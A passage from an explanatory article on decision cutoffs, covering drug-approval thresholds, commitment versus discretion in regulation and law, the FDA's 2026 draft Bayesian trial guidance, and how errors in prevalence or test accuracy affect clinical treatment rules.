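Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, use the same reasoning to learn about companies' private beliefs. A company that pays for a trial reveals that its doubts are below some level, which puts an upper limit on the share of approved drugs that are useless. For a $200 million trial and an effective drug worth $25 billion, that limit is 7% with two significant trials and 89% with the loosest protocol. If companies strongly dislike risk, the limits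 fall to 3.5% and 78%. The true shares could be much lower. Shi and colleagues assume that the regulator cannot change its threshold after publishing it.

### Can a cutoff be too strict?

A cutoff strict enough to deter useless drugs may also deter effective drugs with small markets. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count these lost drugs as errors. In their model, companies choose whether to run a trial and how many patients to enrol, and the regulator knows the costs, the revenue and how effectiveness varies among candidates. They define a *critical p-value*, the significance threshold at which a company with a drug exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even. Any stricter threshold loses effective drugs without preventing false approvals, because companies with worse drugs would already not apply. The best threshold is therefore at or above the critical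 p-value.

Hossain and colleagues then estimated the critical threshold for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. In each group, it was close to the customary 0.05 at around the median revenue. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, it was between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.05 would be needlessly strict.

This is weak evidence about how companies behave, because Hossain and colleagues used rough published figures for costs and revenue and did not observe companies deciding whether to run trials. The match with 0.05 also depends on which costs count. Their median fixed cost for a cancer drug is about $650 million and includes research and development, much of which a company has already spent when it decides whether to run the final trial. If the cost is instead the $50 million that Bates and colleagues use, a threshold of 0.05 would deter useless drugs only if approval were worth less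 than $1 billion.

Hossain and colleagues also show that a regulator can misread its own record. Relaxing the threshold can lead companies to submit many drugs that are only slightly better than existing ones, and these often fail their trials. The failure rate among effective drugs can then rise even though the regulator is approving a larger number of them.

Different markets call for different cutoffs, so a single cutoff will be wrong for some drugs. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) therefore has the regulator offer a menu of tests at different prices. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the profit caps to trials that a company can stop at any time. The evidence for a useless drug has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a level of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever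 reaching 100. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could therefore promise $50 million when the evidence first reaches 10 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. Each promise pays a useless drug's company at most $5 million on average, so the company cannot expect to profit by stopping at a lucky moment.

### Courts, flood plains and patents

Legal rules also shape the conduct they judge. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, separates two purposes. When an authority decides only whether to allow a future activity, as in zoning, the best cutoff has the same form as the doctor's. When the purpose of a sanction is to discourage harmful acts in advance, the best cutoff becomes

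**(Chilled × Loss) / (Deterred × Gain)**

"Deterred" is the number of harmful acts that a slightly higher chance of punishment would prevent, and "Chilled" is the number of harmless acts it would discourage. "Loss" is the social value of each harmless act lost, and "Gain" is the social value of each harmful act prevented. If the higher chance of punishment would discourage twice as many harmless acts as harmful ones, but preventing a harmful act were worth three times as much as keeping a harmless one, the cutoff would be 2/3. The formula doesn't include the share of defendants who are guilty.

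When a court moves its cutoff to reach a fixed posterior probability, the move can also change the posterior by changing how people behave. Kaplow notes that a higher cutoff makes people less afraid to do harmless things, so more harmless acts may end up in court, and the posterior at the new cutoff may be lower than expected. The drawback of his formula is that people's responses to a small change in punishment are much harder to measure than base rates. Drug approval serves both purposes, since it affects which drugs companies develop as well as which they may sell, and Kaplow says that such cases need a combination of the two formulas.

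The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the general argument for commitment in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They describe a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government has to pay for the protection. If the government had committed in advance not to protect the houses, people would have stayed away, but only if they believed it. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but inventors who expect that will invent less.

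Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in these cases is neither foolish nor short-sighted. The problem arises because each decision, taken on its own merits, ignores how people's expectation of it affected their earlier choices. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that this can happen even in a society of identical households.

This argument supports commitment, but not necessarily to a constant cutoff. In *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (2017), McClellan studies a regulator that can bind itself while the company remains free to abandon its trial. A constant cutoff is not optimal in this case, because when the company is about to quit, the regulator gains by lowering the cutoff to keep the research going. If the company can also bind itself, a constant cutoff is optimal.

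### Predictable mistakes

At the bedside, few patients can react to the cutoff, so the main reason to bind the doctor is to prevent later errors. Binding a doctor who would otherwise forget the prior and treat everybody would gain 27.5 units per 1,000 people.

There is plenty of evidence that people combine information less well than formulas do. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about health and behaviour with those of a fixed formula or table. The formulas and tables were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians' experience did not remove the gap. They were substantially better than the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%.

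In 2018, Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined how well people do when they see a formula's answer and may overrule it. They studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with worse hires on average. If they had mostly been using good private information, they should have ended up with better hires. Hiring is not medicine, but this is a more direct test of overriding than a comparison of clinicians with formulas.

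A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of the drug-safety alerts in computerised prescribing systems. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so the high override rate doesn't mean the clinicians were usually wrong. A formula that is right more often than its users can still be wrong in the cases where they have good reason to disagree, and a strict commitment to it prevents them from acting on those reasons.

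### A rule that others can check

A stated cutoff lets a patient, a company or a court compare each decision with the rule. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules partly because departures from them are obvious. Bates and colleagues quote a 2021 study by Janiaud and colleagues, who found no consistent FDA standard for "substantial evidence" in cases where the agency applied flexible criteria. Without such a standard, outsiders have trouble telling whether a particular approval was an exception.

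Checking the calculation will not reveal whether someone chose the prior or the utilities to get a particular answer. Checking also requires only that the rule be public. A hospital could publish its cutoff, let doctors depart from it and ask them to explain why, so the ability to check is a better argument for publishing the rule than for binding doctors to it.

### Evidence that nobody listed

All these arguments assume that the rule covers what actually happens. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to choose one plan for a whole lifetime that allows for every possible event. Savage thought this impossible, and applied his theory to what he called *small worlds*, simplified problems that leave out most of reality.

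The table for the three-result test leaves out facts that the doctor may learn later. Suppose a patient tests positive, and the doctor then learns that the patient takes a medicine which makes 60% of healthy people test positive. The likelihood ratio of the result is then 0.60/0.60 = 1 instead of 12, so the probability of illness is still 10% and the doctor should not treat. A doctor bound to the original table would have to treat. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the comparison of clinicians with formulas, gave a similar case. A formula may predict correctly that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

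An *override clause* allows for such cases. In the running example, we can calculate how strong the outside evidence must be to justify an override, if it is independent of the test's errors. The last column shows the average loss if a doctor reverses the rule's decision for no good reason.

| Result | Action under the rule | Evidence needed to reverse it | Loss per needless reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
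| Positive | Treat | 10.7 times as likely in the healthy | 0.207 |
| Doubtful | Treat | 1.07 times as likely in the healthy | 0.003 |
| Negative | Do not treat | 7.9 times as likely in the ill | 0.043 |

A hospital could reasonably let doctors decide for themselves when a test result is doubtful, but require a second opinion before they withhold treatment from a patient who tests positive.

Override clauses are much more dangerous when others respond to the rule. Suppose the FDA required two significant trials but still approved 1 in 100 of the useless drugs that failed. A useless drug's chance of approval would rise from 0.06% to 1.06%, and a company would break even on testing one if approval were worth $4.7 billion instead of $80 billion.

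*Scheduled revision* avoids this by changing the rule only for future cases. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect after two years, with a quicker route for emergencies. Nobody could then change the rule to suit a case already under consideration. The delay doesn't help the patient taking the medicine, though, and revision can discourage people if it applies to past decisions. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only after they begin, and work out when a regulator should commit not to reopen its decision.

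A third option is to fix *model checks* beforehand. In the running example, about 105 of every 1,000 people should test positive. The hospital could suspend the rule and re-examine its figures if the number fell below 76 or rose above 134, about three standard deviations either way. Because the hospital chose the limits in advance, nobody can invoke them just to escape an unwelcome instruction. But a check can miss faults that offset each other. If the illness rose to 15% of people while the test began to detect only 40% of cases, about 103 of every 1,000 people would test positive, and the hospital would not notice either change.

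## How does this cutoff differ from a 5% significance level?

Researchers who test hypotheses at the 5% level also end up comparing a likelihood ratio with a cutoff. They choose how often the rule may wrongly treat a healthy person, and the cutoff follows from that rate. A Bayesian instead calculates the cutoff from the prior odds and H/B and accepts whatever error rate results.

### The best rule for a given error rate

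Neyman and Pearson linked error rates to likelihood ratios in a 1933 paper that proposed rules to govern behaviour. Suppose a rule may treat at most a share α of healthy people, called the *significance level*. The rule's *power*, or sensitivity, is the share of ill people it treats. The *Neyman–Pearson lemma* states that the most powerful rule within this limit treats whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds k, where k is the number at which the rule treats exactly a share α of healthy people.

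To prove this, suppose someone alters the rule by dropping some results above k and adding some below it. If the dropped results cover a share s of healthy people, they cover more than k × s of the ill, because each has a likelihood ratio above k. The added results can cover at most a share s of the healthy, or the rule would exceed α, so they cover less than k × s of the ill. The altered rule therefore treats fewer ill people.

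In the running example, a doctor working at the 5% level treats only after a positive result, because exactly 5% of healthy people test positive. The Bayesian rule also treats after a doubtful result, which raises expected utility by only 0.75 units per 1,000 people.

It can be much larger. For the test with a numerical score, where healthy people average 0 and ill people average 2, the 5% level puts the cutoff at 1.645 whatever the prior. The gains below are again in utility units per 1,000 people, compared with treating nobody.

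| Prior | Share of the healthy treated under the Bayesian rule | Gain, Bayesian rule | Gain, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3.3% | 5% | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 14% | 26.5 | 23.3 |
| 30% | 35% | 101.4 | 74.9 |

The two rules are the same at a prior of 3.3%, because the Bayesian cutoff at that prior is a likelihood ratio of 3.63, which corresponds to a score of 1.645. At a prior of 30%, the 5% rule does worse than treating everybody, which would gain 85 units.

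### Objections to a fixed error rate

In medical research, the customary 5% significance level counts errors in both directions. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by looking significantly better than placebo and a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse. Researchers then recruit enough patients to give an effective drug an 80% or 90% chance of passing.

Manski repeats the objections that he and Tetenov made to these conventions in 2016. The theory doesn't explain why a clinician should accept a 10 to 20% chance of missing a better treatment but only a 5% chance of adopting one that is no better. The error rates also don't reflect how much patients lose from an error. The standard theory compares only two treatments, while clinicians often have several. Another objection is that researchers usually test one primary outcome. In trials of the anticoagulant warfarin, that outcome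 is stroke, and major bleeding is secondary, although patients care about both.

One of Manski's examples is an early Chinese trial of lopinavir–ritonavir, a pair of antiviral drugs, in severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the investigators concluded that they had observed no benefit. Manski objects that this reasoning places the burden of proof on the new treatment, which is reasonable only when standard care works well, and no standard treatment for COVID-19 worked well in early 2020.

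The deaths in this trial were weak evidence about whether the drugs worked. Whatever size of benefit we assume, the data are at most 1.6 times as likely if the drugs had that benefit as if they had none. A likelihood ratio of 1.6 would raise a prior probability of benefit from 10% to 15%, or from 50% to 62%. The decision therefore depended mostly on the prior and the side effects, and "no benefit" was a poor summary. The drugs did turn out not to work. In RECOVERY, a British trial with about 5,000 patients in this comparison, 23% of patients on the drugs died within 28 days, compared with 22% of those without them. Putting the burden of proof on the new treatment gave the right answer here, and it often will if most promising treatments turn out to be useless.

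Manski recommends choosing rules and trial sizes by their largest possible regret, which doesn't require a prior. Regret is the probability of an error multiplied by what patients lose from it. He and Tetenov applied this to MSLT-II, a melanoma trial that compared removing patients' lymph nodes with monitoring them. The investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which amounts to a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov counted lymphoedema, a swelling that the operation can cause, as a loss of one fifth of a patient's welfare. They found that 244 patients per arm would keep regret below 0.0085 whatever the truth was, compared with the 971 and 968 patients enrolled in the trial's two arms.

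### What a fixed error rate protects against

Manski is also wary of priors, and quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis can satisfy every axiom of rationality and still do badly in practice if the prior is inappropriate. The best argument for a fixed error rate is based on the same worry, because the company that runs a trial has a reason to prefer an optimistic prior.

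Suppose approval requires a posterior probability of at least 97.5% that a drug is better than placebo. If the prior is flat, meaning that it favours no effect size over any other, a useless drug passes 2.5% of the time, just as it would under the conventional test. If the company instead uses a prior equivalent to an earlier trial of the same size whose result only just reached significance, a useless drug passes 21% of the time. The regulator should count the earlier trial if it was sound and relevant, but if the company chose it from several because it looked good, the regulator has unintentionally let the false approval rate rise eightfold. A regulator that holds the rate at 2.5% doesn't have to find out how the earlier trial was chosen or whether it was sound. A fixed rate can also discourage companies from testing useless drugs at all, provided it is low enough given the profits at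 stake.

A fixed error rate also makes trials easier to compare, because an outsider can check it for a cancer trial and a heart trial without knowing anyone's prior. But the same error rate doesn't make approvals equally reliable. With a 2.5% error rate and 90% power, about 3% of approved drugs are useless if half of the candidates work, and 20% are useless if only one in ten does.

*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) offers a weaker defence. It argues that because expected utility theory has well-documented faults, the theory need not replace significance testing, and scientists should choose whichever suits their circumstances. These faults, which Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979, are mainly ways people's actual choices depart from the theory. Such departures give a regulator little reason to ignore the consequences of its errors.

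### An error rate for each disease

To see how far 2.5% is from the error rate a Bayesian regulator would choose, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the best error rate and trial size for 25 of the leading causes of premature death in the United States. The 2019 journal version, co-authored with Leah Isakov, used the same method and reported similar figures.

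In their model, a drug either works or is useless and has side effects, each with a prior probability of 50%. The loss per patient from approving a useless drug is 0.07, which they estimated from national data on the harm that medical treatment causes. The loss per patient from rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease. To measure severity, they added the year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability (weighted by how disabling the illness is), then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The result is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

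Two kinds of harm limit the size of the trial. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it suffer its side effects. If it works, each extra patient per arm delays approval for everyone, and the loss from that delay is 0.004% of the loss from rejecting the drug.

We can rebuild the cutoffs from these inputs. Statisticians scale the trial's result to a score that averages 0 for useless drugs, with a standard deviation of 1. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that an effective drug improves patients' outcomes by one eighth of a standard deviation, so with n patients per arm its average score is m = √(n/2) / 8. The likelihood ratio of a score z is exp(mz − m²/2), and setting this equal to the likelihood-ratio cutoff k gives

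**z = m/2 + ln(k)/m**

With equal priors, k is simply 0.07 divided by the severity.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood-ratio cutoff k | 0.099 | 1.4 |
| Patients per arm | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Average score of an effective drug, m | 2.83 | 4.34 |
| Score needed for approval | 0.60 | 2.25 |
| Chance that a useless drug passes | 27.5% | 1.2% |

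Montazerhodjat and Lo report 27.9% and 1.2%. The pancreatic cancer figure here differs slightly from theirs because the severity and the 0.07 are rounded. The usual 2.5% corresponds to a score of 1.96.

A likelihood-ratio cutoff of 0.099 means that the regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug even if it has only a 9% chance of working. The arithmetic is the same as for the doctor's treatment threshold. Of every 11 such drugs, one works and spares each patient a loss of 0.71, while each of the other ten causes a loss of 0.07 per patient, or 0.70 in total.

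Suppose a regulator evaluates 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones, each in a trial with 1,027 patients per arm. With the customary cutoff, it approves 2 or 3 of the useless drugs and rejects 19 of the effective ones. With the looser cutoff, it approves 28 useless drugs and rejects one effective one. If each error is weighted by the harm Montazerhodjat and Lo assign to it, the errors under the customary cutoff do almost five times as much damage as those under the looser one.

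Pancreatic cancer is the extreme case. The best rate is 16.6% for cirrhosis, 5.1% for Alzheimer's disease and 1.3% for diabetes. Across the 25 diseases, the median best rate is 4.5%, and the best rate is above 2.5% for 20 diseases and below it for five.

### What the customary test implies

Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked out which losses would justify a conventional trial. A trial with a false-positive rate of 2.5% and 90% power needs 1,345 patients per arm, which makes m equal to 3.24. A score of 1.96 then has a likelihood ratio of 3.0. With equal priors, this test is the best one only if wrongly approving a drug is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If approving a useless drug has a loss of 0.07, the disease would have a severity of about 0.02, far milder than any of the 25 diseases.

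The implied ratio also changes with trial size. It is 4.8 with 1,005 patients per arm (80% power) and 1.8 with 1,664 (95% power), though the harm to a patient from a wrong decision is the same in both. With 5,000 patients per arm, a score of 1.96 would still count as significant, even though it would be about 1,450 times as likely from a useless drug as from one with the assumed effect.

The factor of 3 combines the prior odds with the relative harm of the two errors, so it doesn't prove that the regulator is too cautious. A regulator who thought that one candidate in four works, and who considered both errors equally harmful, would choose the same test.

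### How solid is the 27.9%?

The model equates the harm of rejecting an effective drug with the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have removed all the death and disability the disease causes. That is hard to reconcile with an effect of one eighth of a standard deviation. If the drug would remove a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, Montazerhodjat and Lo's formulas give a best error rate of about 3.6%.

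The figure for the harm of approving a useless drug is just as rough. It is 0.07 for all 25 diseases, though cancer drugs are often more toxic than most medicines. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that data from a drug's earlier trials could replace it. They count only harm to health, not what patients or insurers pay for a useless drug.

Montazerhodjat and Lo justify the equal priors by *equipoise*, the ethical principle that researchers should randomise patients only when the better treatment is in real doubt. But there can be real doubt without exactly even odds, and the best error rate is very sensitive to the odds. They report that a 60% prior probability that the drug works would raise the best error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. An error rate above 50% means approving some drugs that do slightly worse than placebo in the trial. At a prior of 10%, their formulas give about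 3.8%. If the drug would also remove only a tenth of the disease's burden, the best rate falls to 1.4%, which is stricter than the customary test.

So the analysis gives much stronger support to the claim that no single error rate suits every disease than to any particular rate. Montazerhodjat and Lo accept that the prior shouldn't stay at 50%, and think the FDA is best placed to improve it because it sees every company's data. They propose that a panel of patients, doctors, companies and policymakers estimate the costs, but would leave the decisions to the FDA alone.

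### What the FDA now proposes to accept

In January 2026 the FDA moved some way towards this with *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies that run trials. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked for comments by 13 March, before work on the final version. The FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance, since a trade newsletter, Clinical Leader, still called it a draft on 5 June in *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026). Even a final version would not bind the agency or the companies.

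Under the draft, a Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

**Pr(d > a) > c**

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the posterior probability that the sponsor must reach. The FDA describes these ways of choosing a and c:

- The sponsor can calibrate them so that a useless drug passes no more than 2.5% of the time. The FDA thinks this may suit complicated adaptive trials and trials whose prior carries no outside information.
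- The sponsor and the FDA can interpret the posterior directly. If it gives a 98% probability that the drug works, they ask whether a 2% chance of a useless drug is small enough. This requires a prior that accurately summarises the existing evidence.
- They can weigh benefits against risks, taking into account how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. In the fullest version, they choose the criterion that minimises the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and refusing effective ones.

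Montazerhodjat and Lo minimise the expected loss, and the doctor's cutoff is derived the same way. The probability c then corresponds to the treatment threshold, H/(H + B). Setting c at 97.5% would imply that approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. With the losses they use, c would be 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. The draft includes no example of a trial whose criterion was chosen by minimising expected loss.

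Before the trial starts, the sponsor's protocol should contain the complete prior, the evidence behind it, the reasons for leaving other evidence out, and the statistical model for the data. It should justify a and c and give a criterion for every interim analysis at which the trial could stop early for success. The FDA also wants to know in advance how the analysis will handle data that contradict the prior, and how much the conclusion would change under other reasonable priors. For trials without the 2.5% calibration, sponsors should estimate how often a conclusion that the drug works would be correct. This corresponds to the 57.1% of positive results that belong to ill people in the running example.

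Several of these demands address optimistic priors. The FDA warns that a prior that gives adult trial data full weight could meet the success criterion for children before any child had enrolled, so sponsors will often have to give the adult data less weight. It advises against measuring a prior's influence by how much it raises the error rate for useless drugs, arguing that a prior based on evidence of benefit already conflicts with the assumption that the drug does nothing. That reasoning holds if the evidence is sound, but a regulator who doubts the evidence would still want to know the error rate.

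In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a March 2026 commentary in *JAMA*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek consider the break with the 2.5% rule for informative priors the most notable change. They approve of it and find much of the draft heartening. Their main concern is that sponsors could use a favourable prior to slip in optimistic assumptions. They want sponsors to state the prior clearly and reviewers to be able to see how much it influences the result, and they think the draft already handles both well. They find the advice on success criteria less concrete, which leaves room for case-by-case decisions, but they insist that both sides agree on the criteria in advance.

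Other statisticians object to keeping the 2.5% rule anywhere in a Bayesian trial. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) reports the biostatistician Frank Harrell's view that combining the two creates confusion, because decision makers need the probability that this drug works, not a long-run error rate. Ji thinks the effect of calibrating a Bayesian rule this way is still unclear.

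Gelman and colleagues write that both the prior and the data model need checking when the results arrive, and that either may need revision. The draft has sponsors report such checks, but it leaves open what should happen to a success criterion agreed in advance if the prior behind it turns out to be wrong.

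## What happens when the prior or the test figures are wrong?

The rule in the running example is based on a 10% prior probability of illness. If only 5% of the group is ill, the likelihood-ratio cutoff is 19 × 0.125 = 2.375 instead of 1.125, so the doubtful result, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, no longer justifies treatment. Of 1,000 people, 15 ill people and about 238 healthy ones have doubtful results. If all of them are treated, the ill gain 6.0 units and the healthy lose 11.9, a net loss of 5.9. The old rule still gains 3.75 units overall because it also treats people with positive results, but treating only those people would gain 9.6.

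As Manski points out, a doctor only needs to know whether the probability of illness is above or below the treatment threshold. A wrong prior therefore does no harm unless it leads to the wrong action after some result. The table gives the loss from continuing to treat after positive and doubtful results, in units per 1,000 people.

| True prevalence | Correct cutoff | Best rule | Loss from keeping the old rule |
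|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.04 | Treat after a positive result | 8.5 |
| 5% | 2.375 | Treat after a positive result | 5.9 |
| 8% | 1.44 | Treat after a positive result | 1.9 |
| 15% | 0.71 | Treat after a positive or doubtful result | 0 |
| 50% | 0.125 | Treat everybody | 2.5 |

The old rule is the best one for any prevalence from 9.4% to 46.7%. The doctor's estimate of 10% is close to the lower end, so the rule would still be best if the true prevalence were much higher, but not if it were below 9.4%.

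### When only the prevalence has changed

*Label shift* occurs when an illness becomes more or less common but the test still gives each result as often as before among the ill and among the healthy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, changing populations and changing clinical practice as causes. The likelihood ratios are still correct, so the doctor only has to put the new prior odds into the cutoff formula.

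A prediction model needs an extra step when the prevalence changes, because its output already includes the old prevalence. Suppose a model built when 10% of people were ill gives a patient with a positive result a 57.1% probability of illness. If the prevalence is now 5%, the doctor multiplies 57.1% by 0.05/0.10 and the remaining 42.9% by 0.95/0.90, then rescales the two figures to add up to 100%. This lowers the patient's probability of illness to 38.7%. For a doubtful result, the same correction lowers 11.8% to 5.9%. The doctor can instead leave the model's output unchanged and raise the treatment threshold from 11.1% to 20.9%, which leads to the same actions.

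*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* also suggests resetting the threshold of a yes-or-no classifier to preserve its balance of sensitivity and specificity. That is the wrong target for a doctor maximizing expected utility. Under label shift, the old rule would still treat 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, but at a prevalence of 5% the best rule treats only 60% of the ill and 5% of the healthy.

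*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) separates the prevalence in a data set from the prevalence where doctors will use the model, which may be unknown. In the running example, the hospital can estimate the prevalence where the model is used by counting positive tests. The share of people who test positive is 5% plus 0.55 times the prevalence, so if 78 of 1,000 people test positive, the estimated prevalence is 5.1%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. This estimate is more sensitive than the model check that suspended the rule below 76 or above 134 positives. At a prevalence of 5%, an average of 77.5 people per 1,000 test positive, so the model check would miss it more often than not.

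### When the test behaves differently too

Counting positives works only if the test figures are still right, and often they aren't. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's sensitivity and specificity tend to change with prevalence. Doctors diagnose diabetes when a person's fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, and every measurement has some error. A person whose true level is 7.1 will often measure below 7.0, while a person at 12 hardly ever will. In a population where diabetes is rare, many of the people who have it are only just above 7.0, so the test misses more of them. Most healthy people there are well below 7.0, so there are fewer false positives.

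Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the effect of raising and lowering the average level while keeping the diagnostic threshold fixed. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by up to 30 percentage points, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

A test's measured accuracy also depends on which subjects researchers choose. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection that researchers first tried on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In the general population, they were only 72% and 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, the probability of infection after a positive result is 78% using the first set of figures and 50% using the second. A doctor with a treatment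 threshold of 11.1% would treat in either case, but a doctor with a threshold of 60% would treat only if using the first set.

A standard adjustment for this would rely on the usual expectation that a test looks more sensitive and less specific among patients whom another doctor has referred to a specialist. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, checked this expectation using 156 studies of 13 tests. The illness being tested for was generally more common among referred patients, with a median prevalence of 32% compared with 19% among the others.

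| Type of test | Sensitivity in non-referred patients, compared with referred | Specificity in non-referred patients, compared with referred |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and symptoms (7 tests) | 3 to 30 points higher | 12 points lower to 3 points higher |
| Biomarkers (4 tests) | 11 points lower to 21 points higher | 1 to 19 points lower |
| Questionnaire for dementia | 10 points higher | 7 points lower |
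| Ultrasound for sinusitis | 22 points lower | 7 points lower |

All seven signs and symptoms had higher sensitivity in patients who had not been referred, which is the opposite of what is usually expected. The evidence for any single test is thin. The confidence intervals for referred and non-referred patients overlapped for every sign and symptom except loss of smell in COVID-19. Across tests, the differences go in both directions, so no single correction would suit every test.

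If the positive result in the running example became 22 percentage points less common among the ill and 7 points more common among the healthy, as with the ultrasound test, its likelihood ratio would fall from 12 to 3.2, and the probability of illness after a positive result would fall from 57% to 26%. Recalculating the prior wouldn't reveal this change in the test's accuracy. The hospital would have to find out which patients were really ill, and that information is usually scarce.

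### Not being sure of the prior

Suppose the doctor thinks prevalences of 5% and 15% are equally likely. For a single patient, the doctor should act as if the prevalence were known to be 10%. The net gain from treatment, qB − (1 − q)H, is linear in the probability of illness q, so its average depends only on the average of q. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, use this argument to show that a doctor who maximises expected utility needs only the mean of an uncertain risk.

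A doctor who is unsure of the prevalence should average its possible values and then apply Bayes' theorem. It is easy to make the mistake of averaging the probabilities of illness instead. If the prevalence is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, a positive result means a 38.7% probability of illness in the first case and 67.9% in the second. The simple average is 53.3%, but the correct answer is 57.1%, the same as for a known prevalence of 10%. Positive results are more common when the prevalence is 15% (132.5 per 1,000 people instead of 77.5), so a positive result is evidence for the higher figure.

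The spread around the mean prevalence affects decisions about later patients, because each test result is evidence about the prevalence. After one positive result, the doctor's mean prevalence for the next patient rises from 10% to 11.3%, which is enough to justify treating without a test. After three negative results in a row instead, it falls to 9.3%, and the doctor should stop treating patients with doubtful results. A doctor who was certain that the prevalence was 10% would keep that estimate whatever the results.

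The spread also affects the value of learning the prevalence. A survey that settled whether it was 5% or 15% would let the doctor treat doubtful results only in the second case. That would gain 3.7 units per 1,000 people on average, compared with 0.75 for always treating them. The doctor who is certain of 10% would expect to gain nothing from the survey. A rule fixed in advance can allow for learning if it specifies both the cutoff for the first patient and how the prior will change with the results.

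### Predictions from small samples

Many prediction models add up a patient's risk factors, each with an estimated weight, and use an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a probability. The usual *plug-in prediction* treats the best estimate of each weight as exact. A Bayesian model can instead average the probabilities over all plausible weights, which gives the posterior mean.

The averaged and plug-in predictions differ because the curve is not straight. Suppose two totals, −4 and −2, are equally plausible for a patient. The curve turns them into risks of 1.8% and 11.9%, which average 6.9%. The plug-in prediction uses the middle total, −3, and gives 4.7%. If the treatment threshold is 5%, only the averaged prediction leads to treatment.

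Sadatsafavi and Riley compared the methods on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments with 40,830 patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days. They built models from random samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 patients, using seven predictors such as age and pulse rate, and tested each model on the patients left out. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size, with four priors for the weights, and measured how much more net benefit each model gave than the better of treating everybody and treating nobody.

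With 500 patients and a treatment threshold of 2%, the posterior mean added 19.5% more net benefit than the plug-in prediction, averaged over the priors. The absolute gain was small, about one extra correctly treated patient for every 2,900, because at that low a threshold treating everybody is nearly as good as using a model. Under one standard prior, a posterior-mean model built from 250 patients did as well as a plug-in model built from about 327. The advantage shrank as the samples grew.

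In a second test, on invented data, the posterior mean did better at low and middle thresholds but slightly worse at the highest one. This is consistent with the theory, because the posterior mean is the best guide on average only if the prior describes how the true weights vary, and the priors in this test were convenient defaults. Averaging also pulls low risks upwards, which probably pushed some patients over a high threshold who should have stayed below it.

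Sadatsafavi and Riley use the example of Sam, a 61-year-old with a heart attack, to show how much the choice of method can matter to one person. They fitted several models to the same 500 patients, only 27 of whom had died. Depending on the method, Sam's predicted risk of death was between 3.2% and 5.0%, a range that includes a plausible treatment threshold of 4%. Under one of the priors, the plug-in prediction was 3.6% and the posterior mean was 4.0%, with a 95% credible interval from 1.3% to 9.1%.

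### Choosing by maximum regret

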